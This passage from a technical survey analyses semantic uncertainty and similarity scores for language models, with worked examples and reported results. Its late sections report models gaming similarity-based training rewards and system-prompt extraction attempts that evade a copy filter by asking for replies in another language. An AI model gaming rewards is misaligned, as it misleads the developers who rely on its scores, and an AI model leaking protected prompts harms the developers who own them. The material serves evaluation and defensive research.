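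Lamb and colleagues address this by fitting the sampling temperature T instead of using a common value such as 0.5 or 1. A simple way is to choose the T that makes the reference answers in a calibration set most probable, then sample new answers at that T. Fitting this single temperature generally improved calibration and AUROC more than two methods with many more parameters, one of which chooses a separate temperature for every token position. Lamb and colleagues argue that the more flexible methods partly fit filler words, while a single temperature has to suit whole answers.

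A fitted temperature is acceptable if the application only needs to know how likely the answer is to be right. But with any T other than 1, the score no longer describes the model's own distribution.

### Uncertainty about a question

Semantic entropy gives one value for the whole question. In the medical example, the clusters have probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so the semantic entropy is 0.82. The entropy of the five strings is 1.44, because it also counts the choice between "pediatrician", "paediatrician" and "children's doctor" as uncertainty.

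Hard clusters work less well for longer answers, which differ in more details. Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of a model's answers on SQuAD and the number of clusters. If ten sampled answers form ten clusters, the entropy estimated from cluster sizes is log 10, or 2.30, whether the answers are nearly the same or have nothing in common.

Pooled scores give a softer entropy, the average of −log S over the model's outputs:

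−Σ p(y|x) log S(y).

At τ = 0.05 this is 1.18 in the medical example, between the entropy of the clusters and that of the strings. The measure by Nguyen and colleagues, called Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy or SNNE, is an estimate of the same quantity with two constants added. It uses exp(f/τ) where the similarity weight is exp((f − 1)/τ), with f the similarity of two answers, and it sums over the n samples instead of averaging. If f is 1 for an answer and itself, each sum is therefore exp(1/τ) · n · Ŝ(aᵢ). Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the answers gives

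U = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Ŝ(aᵢ) − log n − 1/τ.

The constants don't affect AUROC, but with ten samples and τ = 0.05 they subtract 22.3, so the raw value is a negative number with no direct interpretation. If the weights are 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, Ŝ(aᵢ) is the share of samples in aᵢ's cluster, and the first term equals the semantic entropy estimated from those shares. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this result, using a similarity function chosen to eliminate the constants.

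On five sets of questions, SNNE had an average AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. Its lead ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the five other models. Adding the model's token probabilities improved SNNE's AUROC by at most 0.01. The main runs measured similarity by word overlap, so they support using soft weights rather than hard clusters, but they are not evidence for using sentence embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues also used word overlap with the reference to decide which answers were right, which may have favoured SNNE.

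The advantage was larger on summaries. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, SNNE scored 0.64 at finding the worst summaries, as graded by BERTScore, and semantic entropy scored 0.36. But the plain average of word overlap between samples scored 0.58, so most of the improvement came from dropping the clusters.

SentSAR, by Duan and colleagues, is an earlier measure of the same kind. It averages the uncertainty formula with the temperature t over the sampled answers. The expression inside that formula's logarithm is the pooled score if t = 1, the similarity is the weight k, and the samples include every possible output. Duan and colleagues computed the similarity with a network that takes both answers as input together. In results from 2023–24 for four chat models on two question sets, the average AUROC was 0.727 for SentSAR and 0.653 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was a weak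 baseline in this test, because a measure that used only the probabilities of exact wordings reached 0.675.

Kernel Language Entropy, by Nikitin and colleagues, works on all the pairwise similarities at once. The program arranges them in a matrix, scales it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes the matrix's eigenvalues λᵢ. These are never negative and also add up to 1, so they have an entropy, −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ. For two answers with similarity s, the matrix is

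½ × [1, s; s, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows, and the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is log 2, or 0.69, if the answers are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. At s = 0.8 the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. Semantic entropy would have to choose between 0.69 and 0 for two equally probable answers.

Hard clusters are again a special case. A cluster with m answers and probability p becomes a block of the matrix in which every entry is p/m. This block has one non-zero eigenvalue, p, so the entropy of the whole matrix equals the semantic entropy.

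Nikitin and colleagues also compare answers without embeddings. They use an entailment model to score each pair in both directions, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. These scores become the connections in a graph of answers. A formula borrowed from the physics of heat spreads similarity along the connections, so two answers can count as similar because both are close to a third. The method beat semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations of model and dataset they tested. For Llama 2 70B Chat, its average AUROC over five sets of questions was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy.

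Later comparisons by other teams found no such advantage. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the version that needs only the sampled text matched semantic entropy for two of the six models and did slightly worse for the other four. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that this version had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy in eight of ten tests on Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B. The teams used different rules to decide which answers were right, which may explain part of the disagreement.

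The table compares each measure with semantic entropy as tested in the same study. The rows use different models and questions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measure | Source of similarity | Models | Semantic entropy, AUROC | New measure, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentSAR (2023–24) | Network reading both answers | Four chat models | 0.653 | 0.727 |
| Kernel Language Entropy (2024) | Entailment model | Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.70 | 0.79 |
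| SNNE (2025) | Word overlap | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Embedding clusters (2026) | Sentence embeddings | Llama-2-7B | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Conformal soft clusters (2026) | Sentence embeddings | Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The embedding clusters come from *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, which keeps the entropy formula and replaces only the entailment model. It embeds each answer together with its question, groups the embeddings around representative answers, and chooses the number of groups by how compact and well separated they are. The method had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of 20 model-dataset combinations. Its margins over entailment were small, averaging 0.004 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B, and both models did slightly worse with embeddings on arithmetic word problems. The study also tuned two clustering thresholds separately for each model and dataset. That tuning could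 explain such a small lead, so the fairest reading is that embeddings matched entailment on short answers.

The procedure forms a single cluster only if all the embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise forms at least two. Ten rewordings of one answer would therefore get a positive entropy, which clustering by meaning should prevent.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* reports the largest gain in the table, but it measures correctness by an answer's cosine similarity to the reference. If the encoder gives an answer with a wrong number or name a high similarity, the same error can both mark that answer as correct and put it in the same cluster as the right answers. An evaluation with human labels would be more convincing.

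The method's soft clusters also discard much of the information about answer frequency. Suppose nine of ten replies to a question about Australia's capital are "Sydney" and one is "Canberra", and the cosine between the two answers is 0.3. Under the weight (1 + cos)/2, each reply counts 1 towards its own cluster and 0.65 towards the other. After rescaling, "Sydney" gets an average share of only 0.585, and the entropy is 98% of the maximum, which an even split would give. The paper uses the same nine-to-one example but assumes shares of 0.87 and 0.13, which would require a cosine of about −0.92.

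The word "conformal" refers to how the method sets a cutoff for answering. For a tolerance of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th percentile of the uncertainties of correctly answered calibration questions. If new questions resemble the calibration questions, a correct answer has at least a 90% chance of being accepted. The paper's abstract describes this as a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, but its theorem doesn't limit that rate. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the cutoff should let through about 540 of the right answers, but it could also let through 200 of the 400 wrong ones, making 27% of the accepted answers wrong. In the paper's experiments, the error rate among accepted answers was 8.8% at this tolerance, a good result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

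Changing the sampling temperature can matter more than changing the measure. Lamb and colleagues computed semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B from samples at three temperatures, and each time used it to score the same set of separately generated answers. On SQuAD, AUROC was 0.590 at T = 1, 0.653 at T = 0.5 and 0.707 at the fitted temperature. On TriviaQA, it was 0.755, 0.833 and 0.849. These differences are as large as many reported gains from new measures, so a comparison of measures should fit the temperature for each one.

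### Predicting a reference answer

If a reference answer a* is available, S(a*) measures how strongly the model favours it in any wording. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, use a score of this form to evaluate retrieval, the practice of looking up documents and adding them to the prompt. They calculate

P(a*|x) = Σ k(c,a*) p(c|x), summed over the semantic clusters c,

once without the retrieved text and once with it. The difference is the text's usefulness to that model. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the text is worth 0.5, while a text that only repeats what the model already knows is worth about 0. Despite the name, which is short for "semantic perplexity", a higher SePer is better.

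The hard version gives a cluster a weight of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The soft version skips the clustering and weights each reply by an entailment model's score for whether the reply implies the reference. Entailment is checked in only this direction, so the reply "a laptop" can count in full towards the reference "a computer" without the reverse being true.

Dai and colleagues compared the measured usefulness of passages with human annotations on seven sets of questions, using ten samples from Llama 2 7B Chat. On the sets whose questions take several steps, they assumed that each step's passage contributes equally. The average correlations were:

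| Measure of the change in the answer | Average correlation with the annotations |
|---|---|
| SePer, soft | 0.64 |
| SePer, hard | 0.62 |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE) | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 |
| Exact match | 0.34 |

The soft version did better than the hard one on all seven sets, but by only 0.001 to 0.026. Most of the improvement over exact matching therefore comes from recognising paraphrases, and little from partial weights.

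SePer's published algorithm adds up the probabilities of the sampled replies without removing duplicates, so a common reply counts too much. If a question has several reference answers, SePer also averages the scores across them. This is reasonable when the references are paraphrases, but if two unrelated answers are both acceptable, a model that always gives one of them scores only 0.5. For such questions, a tester should score each reply by its highest weight against any reference, then average over the replies.

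### Rewarding honest uncertainty

S(a*) is a reasonable description of one model, but a poor reward for training models or ranking them. Suppose a forecasting test asks what the next customer at a shop will buy, and 60% of customers buy a computer and 40% a printer. If the two meanings have a similarity weight of 0, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 earns an average pooled score of

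0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A model that gives "computer" probability q scores 0.4 + 0.2q, so it gets its highest score, 0.60, by always saying "computer". The same incentive exists for questions with a definite answer. A model whose evidence makes one answer 60% likely maximises its expected score by putting all its probability on that answer.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting its actual beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score for forecasts that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. They treat scores as penalties, so lower is better. With the sign reversed, a proper version of the pooled score is the kernel score:

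K(a*) = 2S(a*) − E[k(Y,Y′)],

where Y and Y′ are two independent outputs of the model and E is the average over all such pairs. The second term is large when the model keeps giving the same answer, so a model loses points for being certain and recovers them only if it is right often enough.

| Probability on "computer" | Average pooled score | Average kernel score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
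| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For the honest model, two outputs agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the kernel score is 2 × 0.52 − 0.52 = 0.52. For the certain model, the score is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20.

The rule works for partial weights too. Let r(y) be the true probability of each answer and p(y) the model's. Expanding the products shows that the expected kernel score equals

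Σ r(y) r(z) k(y,z) − Σ (p(y) − r(y)) (p(z) − r(z)) k(y,z),

where both sums run over all pairs of answers y and z. The first sum doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative for a Gaussian weight, and it is zero when p = r, so no model can expect to beat an honest one. In the shop example, the certain model is off by 0.4 on each answer and loses 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, the difference between 0.52 and 0.20.

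Meteorologists score forecasts of quantities such as temperature using a penalty with the same structure. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that this penalty is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. If the distance is 1 − k, the penalty equals (1 − K)/2. With hard clusters, K is one minus the multi-outcome Brier score.

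To estimate the kernel score from n samples, a program can use

2Ŝ(a*) − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ k(yᵢ,yⱼ), summed over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

Leaving out the pairs with i = j prevents the samples from counting as their own neighbours. No token probabilities are necessary.

The kernel score is more sensitive than the pooled score to paraphrases with low weights. If the reference is "pediatrician" and a model always outputs "paediatrician", the assumed weight of 0.55 at τ = 0.05 gives a pooled score of 0.55 but a kernel score of 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. At τ = 0.2 the weight is 0.86 and the kernel score is 0.72. A model that always outputs the American spelling scores 1 at either temperature. Hard clusters are therefore safer when each reference has only one wording, provided the clustering is reliable.

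The logarithm of a meaning's probability is also a proper score if every weight is 0 or 1. With partial weights, log S(a*) can again reward a model for shifting probability away from its honest forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel also warn that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A tester should therefore choose both the score and τ before comparing models.

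### Agreement and truth

Without a reference answer, every measure here tests whether the model's answers agree with each other. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten samples may be versions of the same answer, such as "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney". Pooling then selects the wrong answer with a score close to 1, and semantic entropy is 0. Scoring exact strings might have flagged this question, but only because the wording varied.

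*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* raises the uncertainty when the largest cluster is small, loose or poorly supported, to catch such errors. In its example with nine replies of "Sydney" and one of "Canberra", the adjustment raises the uncertainty from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cutoff of 0.58, and the application declines to answer. But the adjustment multiplies the odds of uncertainty, u/(1 − u), by a factor between 1 and 2, so it cannot raise an uncertainty of 0, which is the value when all ten replies are "Sydney".

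Consistent answers can still be wrong, and better encoders and more samples can't change that. Suppose a model gives consistent answers to 80 of 100 questions, and 8 of those answers are wrong. If an application accepts exactly the consistent answers, 10% of the answers it accepts will be wrong, even if it measures consistency perfectly.

Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, either. A model asked to name a city in France might give ten different cities in ten samples. Its semantic entropy would be as high as ten samples allow, even though every answer would be right.

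A tester can measure how often agreement coincides with truth by grouping answers to labelled questions by score and counting how many are right in each group. If 90% of the answers scoring above 0.8 are right, that is a fair estimate for new questions of the same kind, but it may not hold for another subject or model. An application needs evidence from outside the model's samples, such as a reliable document or a calculation, to check whether a particular answer is true.

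## Testing the score against rewording, duplicates and manipulation

After fixing the encoder, τ and the number of samples, a tester can check the score by changing one thing at a time. The score should barely move if the change keeps the meaning, and move a lot if it doesn't. The tests below can all reuse stored outputs, so they need new embeddings but no new replies from the model.

| Change | What should happen | What a failure means |
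|---|---|---|
| Replace the answer with paraphrases | All versions score nearly the same | τ is too low, or the encoder places the paraphrases too far apart |
| Replace every output that expresses the answer with a single synonym | The score hardly moves | A difference between two models may only reflect their vocabulary |
| Change a negation, number or name in the answer | The score falls to about the probability the model gives the altered answer | Wrong answers leak into the score |
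| Add a vague answer, such as "a doctor" | It scores well below the specific answers | τ is too high |
| Switch encoders and refit τ | Answers and models keep their order | The order depends on the encoder, and only labels can settle it |

### Rewording the answer

In the medical example, the model gives a total probability of 0.60 to the three wordings that recommend a children's specialist. The first test scores each of these wordings as the answer. It also assumes cosines of 0.87 between "paediatrician" and "children's doctor", 0.55 between "paediatrician" and "surgeon", and 0.58 between "children's doctor" and "surgeon".

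| Answer scored | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| pediatrician | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| paediatrician | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| children's doctor | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| family doctor | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The score fails at τ = 0.05. The three wordings' scores differ by up to 0.24, and a tester whose reference was "children's doctor" would conclude that the model strongly prefers a family doctor. At τ = 0.2 the scores differ by at most 0.09, and all three wordings score higher than "family doctor", though "children's doctor" does so by less than 0.01. The spread has to be small compared with the gap to rival answers, because at τ = 10 every answer scores about the same, including the wrong ones.

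The second test keeps "pediatrician" as the answer and changes the outputs. If the model always produced "children's doctor" where it now produces any of the three wordings, the score at τ = 0.05 would fall from 0.41 to 0.06, and if it always produced "pediatrician", the score would rise to 0.60. At τ = 0.2, the corresponding scores are 0.41 and 0.68. These are the largest changes that the bound on wording effects allows.

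Real paraphrases can also get low weights when τ is low. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports average cosine similarities of about 0.93 to 0.95 between paraphrases and the original clinical questions and answers, using the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Such a paraphrase would have a weight of only 0.25 to 0.37 at τ = 0.05, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 at τ = 0.2.

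The high cosines can't confirm that the paraphrases kept their medical meaning, although that study treats them as confirmation. Even the reversed drug instruction in Frias's audit had a cosine of 0.96. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests image-segmentation models with reworded queries, used a large encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to find the cosine cut-off that best identified paraphrases. At its chosen cut-off of 0.825, about a third of the accepted pairs weren't paraphrases. Filtering test paraphrases with the encoder under test is also circular, because it removes the ones that the encoder handles badly. People should check the test paraphrases instead.

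The choice of paraphrasing model matters too. Frank and Afli compared three. A judge model rated one of them best at keeping the meaning, but that one also changed the fewest words. They chose another that scored slightly lower on meaning but changed much more of the text. They repeated every test with six sets of paraphrases, because results from a single set can be unreliable.

Their results give a reason for caution about the encoder test. On one dataset, Qwen3 matched human similarity ratings best, followed by mxbai and e5-mistral. After paraphrasing, the order reversed, although the three were then only about one point apart.

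### Changing the meaning

Any edit to an answer moves its embedding, so if the score falls after someone changes a number, the number may not be the reason. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in tests for bias. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a harmless rewording that changes a similar share of the tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical prompts this way, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance.

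The same comparison works for pooled scores. Let a′ be a version of answer a with a changed meaning, and a″ a paraphrase with about as many changed words. The drop caused by the meaning, over and above the drop caused by the edit, is

[S(a) − S(a′)] − [S(a) − S(a″)] = S(a″) − S(a′).

The original answer's score cancels out, so the test is whether paraphrases score higher than altered versions. A tester can calculate the difference between the two scores for each of perhaps 50 answers and run a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Yang and colleagues found that tests on the probabilities were much more sensitive than counts of changed choices. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85, for example, would not appear in a count of changed choices.

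The altered answer should be one that the model rarely gives. If the model says "20%" half the time and "5%" the other half, both answers should score near 0.5.

### Duplicates in a list of options

The pooled score of an answer doesn't depend on what else is on the list, but its share of the total does. Suppose three options have raw weights of 5, 3 and 2. Dividing each by the total gives shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Adding five exact copies of the second option raises the total from 10 to 25. The first option's share then falls to 0.20, and the second option and its copies together have 0.72, though the question is the same.

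Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, call this option splitting. They tested it on decision models, small networks that assign a probability to every option on a list in one pass, for instance to route customer requests. One message was a question about the interest rate on a credit card. The model Laya-421M gave the correct category, card terms, a probability of 0.91. After the researchers added five paraphrases of a wrong option about finding cash machines, the probability of card terms fell to 0.17, and the six cash-machine options together had 0.82.

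The table gives accuracy over 100 such questions, with and without a discount that Ahmmed and Tuhin designed for near-duplicates.

| Paraphrases of a wrong option | Laya-421M | Laya-421M, discounted | Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 63% | 87% |
| 5 | 56% | 56% | 57% | 74% |

Dilution alone can't explain the fall in accuracy. In the three-option example, the first option still ranks first after the copying, with 0.20 against 0.12 for each copy. For the choice to change, some version of the wrong option must get a higher raw score than the right one. Laya-421M reads all the options together, and the repetition raised the wrong option's score. On 32 of the 100 questions, this changed a correct answer to a wrong one, with the wrong option ahead by a factor of about 3.3 on average.

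Ahmmed and Tuhin write that the Qwen3 model scores each option separately and that the copies therefore can't affect the other options' raw scores. But the prompt they publish for it lists all the options together and asks for a letter, so the options may influence each other in that model too.

Dividing every logit by the same temperature can't correct a wrong choice, because it keeps the options in the same order. When Ahmmed and Tuhin fitted a temperature of 1.11 for Laya-421M, accuracy with five paraphrases stayed at 56%.

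### Discounting near neighbours

Their discount divides each option's weight by the number of options close to it. For option i, this crowd size is

cᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ^γ,

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine between options i and j if it reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise, and sᵢᵢ = 1. The exponent γ makes partial similarities count less. The sum resembles a pooled score in which every option counts once, whatever its probability. The program then uses exp(zᵢ/T)/cᵢ in place of exp(zᵢ/T).

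In the three-option example, each of the six identical copies has a crowd size of 6, so its weight falls from 3 to 0.5. Together the copies weigh 3 again, and the shares return to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Ahmmed and Tuhin prove that this always restores the original shares if the copies have identical embeddings and raw scores, and every other pair of options falls below the cut-off.

Paraphrases don't meet those conditions. Their average cosine on Laya-421M was 0.931, after subtracting a fixed average embedding. With γ = 2, six such paraphrases have a crowd size of 1 + 5 × 0.931² = 5.3 instead of 6, so the group's share is 0.33 instead of 0.30, a small error. Differences in raw scores matter more, because the discount can divide a paraphrase's weight by at most 6 here and can't cancel a lead larger than that.

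On Laya-421M, the discount failed for another reason. Reading the options together had also changed the right option's embedding, making it look even more crowded than the duplicates. On the 32 reversed questions, the average crowd size was 6.6 for the right option and 5.2 for the wrong one, and the discount corrected none of them. A retrained version that kept the options from influencing each other reached 74%.

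Even where the discount worked, it improved accuracy more than it reduced the duplicates' share. On the Qwen3 model, it raised accuracy with five paraphrases from 57% to 74%, but lowered the duplicates' total share only from 0.49 to 0.45. On a set of banking questions, it raised accuracy from 43% to 51% with duplicates but lowered it from 75% to 72% without them. It didn't help on a harder mixed set.

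A discount also needs a test with options that are similar but distinct. Ahmmed and Tuhin replaced the wrong option with up to six narrower categories, which a program shouldn't treat as copies. The discount didn't lower the Qwen3 model's accuracy, which was 85% without it and 86% with it.

Another method limits the total weight near-copies can gain, however many there are. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) developed it in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* for news feeds that people flood with variations of one post. The method links all items closer together than a cut-off distance. Items with exactly the same neighbours form a group, and every group gets the same total weight. The method then averages the weights over a range of cut-offs, so what counts as a copy doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

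Adding five paraphrases of one option to a set of four distinct options gives nine items. Ahmmed and Tuhin's average cosines, 0.931 between paraphrases and 0.463 between distinct options, correspond to distances of 0.37 and 1.04. With a cut-off below 0.37, all nine items count separately and the paraphrased option has 6/9 of the weight. With a cut-off between 0.37 and 1.04, the paraphrases are pooled and it has a quarter. Averaged over cut-offs from 0 to 1.04, its weight is 0.40, compared with 0.67 if every item counts equally, and it can't exceed 0.52 however many paraphrases are added. The general limit that Berriaud and colleagues prove is too loose to be useful at these distances. These weights ignore the model's raw scores, so they can't correct a case like Laya-421M, where the duplicates changed those scores.

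These automatic methods are for lists that other people or programs write. A tester who controls the list can remove the duplicates by hand.

### Who could manipulate the score

People who write the list of options can change the shares without changing the model. Adding paraphrases of an option raises the total share of its meaning. When Ahmmed and Tuhin added five paraphrases of the right option, the average share of its meaning rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Laya-421M and from 0.63 to 0.71 on the Qwen3 model. The discount reduced the 0.71 only to 0.68. If the single highest share wins, an option can instead benefit from added copies of a rival, just as listing "pediatrician" twice let "family doctor" win.

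Whoever writes a reference answer can't raise a model's score by adding duplicates, because the pooled score doesn't depend on the list, but can raise it through wording. In the medical example, the same model scores 0.41 or 0.17 depending on which term the reference uses. A developer who supplies both a model and the references could therefore favour that model, even unintentionally, by writing the references in its usual style. Having independent people write the references and including several paraphrases of each reduces this advantage.

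A model can also learn to raise the score if developers use it as a training reward, and some developers use closely related scores this way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), the main reward is based on the cosine between the model's output and a reference text. The reward is zero below a minimum cosine and rises linearly to 1 above it.

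In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what can go wrong when a model is rewarded for embedding similarity. They trained a model to write artificial medical abstracts that resemble a private collection without ever showing it the originals. Each abstract's reward was its average embedding similarity to the private abstracts, but it earned this only if it also passed a check that it followed its prompt. To judge the results, they trained other language models on the artificial abstracts and measured how well those models predicted the next token of real ones.

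| Abstracts | Average similarity to the private abstracts | Next-token accuracy of GPT-2 trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| From the untrained model | 0.44 | 33.0% |
| Trained with the check | 0.47 | 38.3% |
| Trained without the check | 0.56 | 36.9% |
| The private abstracts themselves | 0.54 | 40.3% |

Without the check, similarity rose but usefulness fell modestly, though training was still better than no training. A developer who looked only at similarity would have picked the worse model. The artificial abstracts became more similar to the private collection than its own abstracts are to each other, which suggests that the model learned to write text near the centre of the collection. A pooled score with a very large τ rewards vague answers for the same reason.

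One-sided measures give a reply full credit for containing the reference, whatever else it contains, so a model may be able to raise its score by adding more text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques and was rewarded for covering the points in human ones. It learned to write far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The measure wasn't an embedding similarity, but any one-sided weight carries the same risk.

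The kernel score removes the incentive to be overconfident, but a model can still exploit the encoder's errors. Developers who train on a similarity score should keep a separate check in the reward, as Xu and colleagues did. They should also evaluate the trained model with an encoder that wasn't used in training and have people read some of the highest-scoring outputs. If scores improve only with the training encoder, the model has probably learned to exploit that encoder's errors.

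### Detecting disclosure in other words

In security, scoring by meaning can help detect whether a model has revealed text it should keep secret, such as a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested a filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words of the system prompt. They ran a set of known extraction attempts, then repeated them with a request to reply in another language. They used a judge model to check whether each reply conveyed the prompt's meaning. The table shows how often the attempts succeeded on one collection of prompts.

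| Model | Original attempts, no filter | Original attempts, filter | Other languages, no filter | Other languages, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |

The filter stops most direct copies from GPT-4.1-mini but few translations, which share hardly any five-word sequences with the original.

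Adding up probabilities over different versions of a text also gives a better estimate of the risk that a model will reproduce memorised training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts every continuation that differs from the original by at most a few tokens, which is hard pooling by edit distance instead of meaning. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 0.14, and including two near-copies raised the total to 0.36. For some passages, the risk rose from 0 to over 0.85. However, edit distance still misses full paraphrases.

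Rare disclosures take many samples to measure. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a disclosure with probability 0.01 needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and that reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000. Their version of beam search gives a lower bound on the probability using about as much compute as 20 samples.

Partial weights are a poor choice for such small probabilities. If ordinary replies have a cosine of 0.65 with the protected text, each has a weight of 0.0009 at τ = 0.05, which gives the same pooled score as a full disclosure in about one of every 1,100 replies. Counting the replies above a cosine threshold is better. Long documents should also be split into separate facts, because a reply that reveals one sentence may have a low cosine with the whole text.

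A detector can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, it flags a harmless reply, perhaps because the reply discusses the same topic as the protected information, and this wastes a reviewer's time or blocks a legitimate answer. In a miss, it lets protected information out. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this trade-off for private data in systems of several AI agents. It used a language model rather than embeddings to score how closely a passage matched each protected item. Searching for exact markers found 8% of the leaks in the test set, while the full detection system found 93%. The next table applies the paper's error rates to 10,000 replies, assuming that 100 disclose private data.

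| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,228 | 3 | 7% |
| 0.72 | 475 | 7 | 16% |
| 0.85 | 119 | 21 | 40% |

The paper reports that 95% of alarms were real at its chosen threshold of 0.72, but half of the 200 passages in that sample were leaks. Where leaks are rare, most of the same detector's alarms would be false. The reported rates are also approximate. For example, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.60 is given as 12.4%, which can't be a simple count out of 100 harmless passages.

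A reply can disclose protected information without restating it. For example, naming a patient's medication can reveal the diagnosis, though the two phrases mean different things and their embeddings may have a low cosine similarity. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) therefore uses a judge model to distinguish exact copies, paraphrases and replies that let a reader infer the protected category. The researchers fixed the judge's threshold on human-labelled data before they looked at the other experiments. In an audited setting, the judge found 95% to 98% of disclosures, and more than 97% of the outputs it flagged were disclosures. The researchers report its results alongside those of an exact-match detector and treat neither as ground truth. Two outside annotators rescored 130 outputs by hand for the cases that were hardest to judge.
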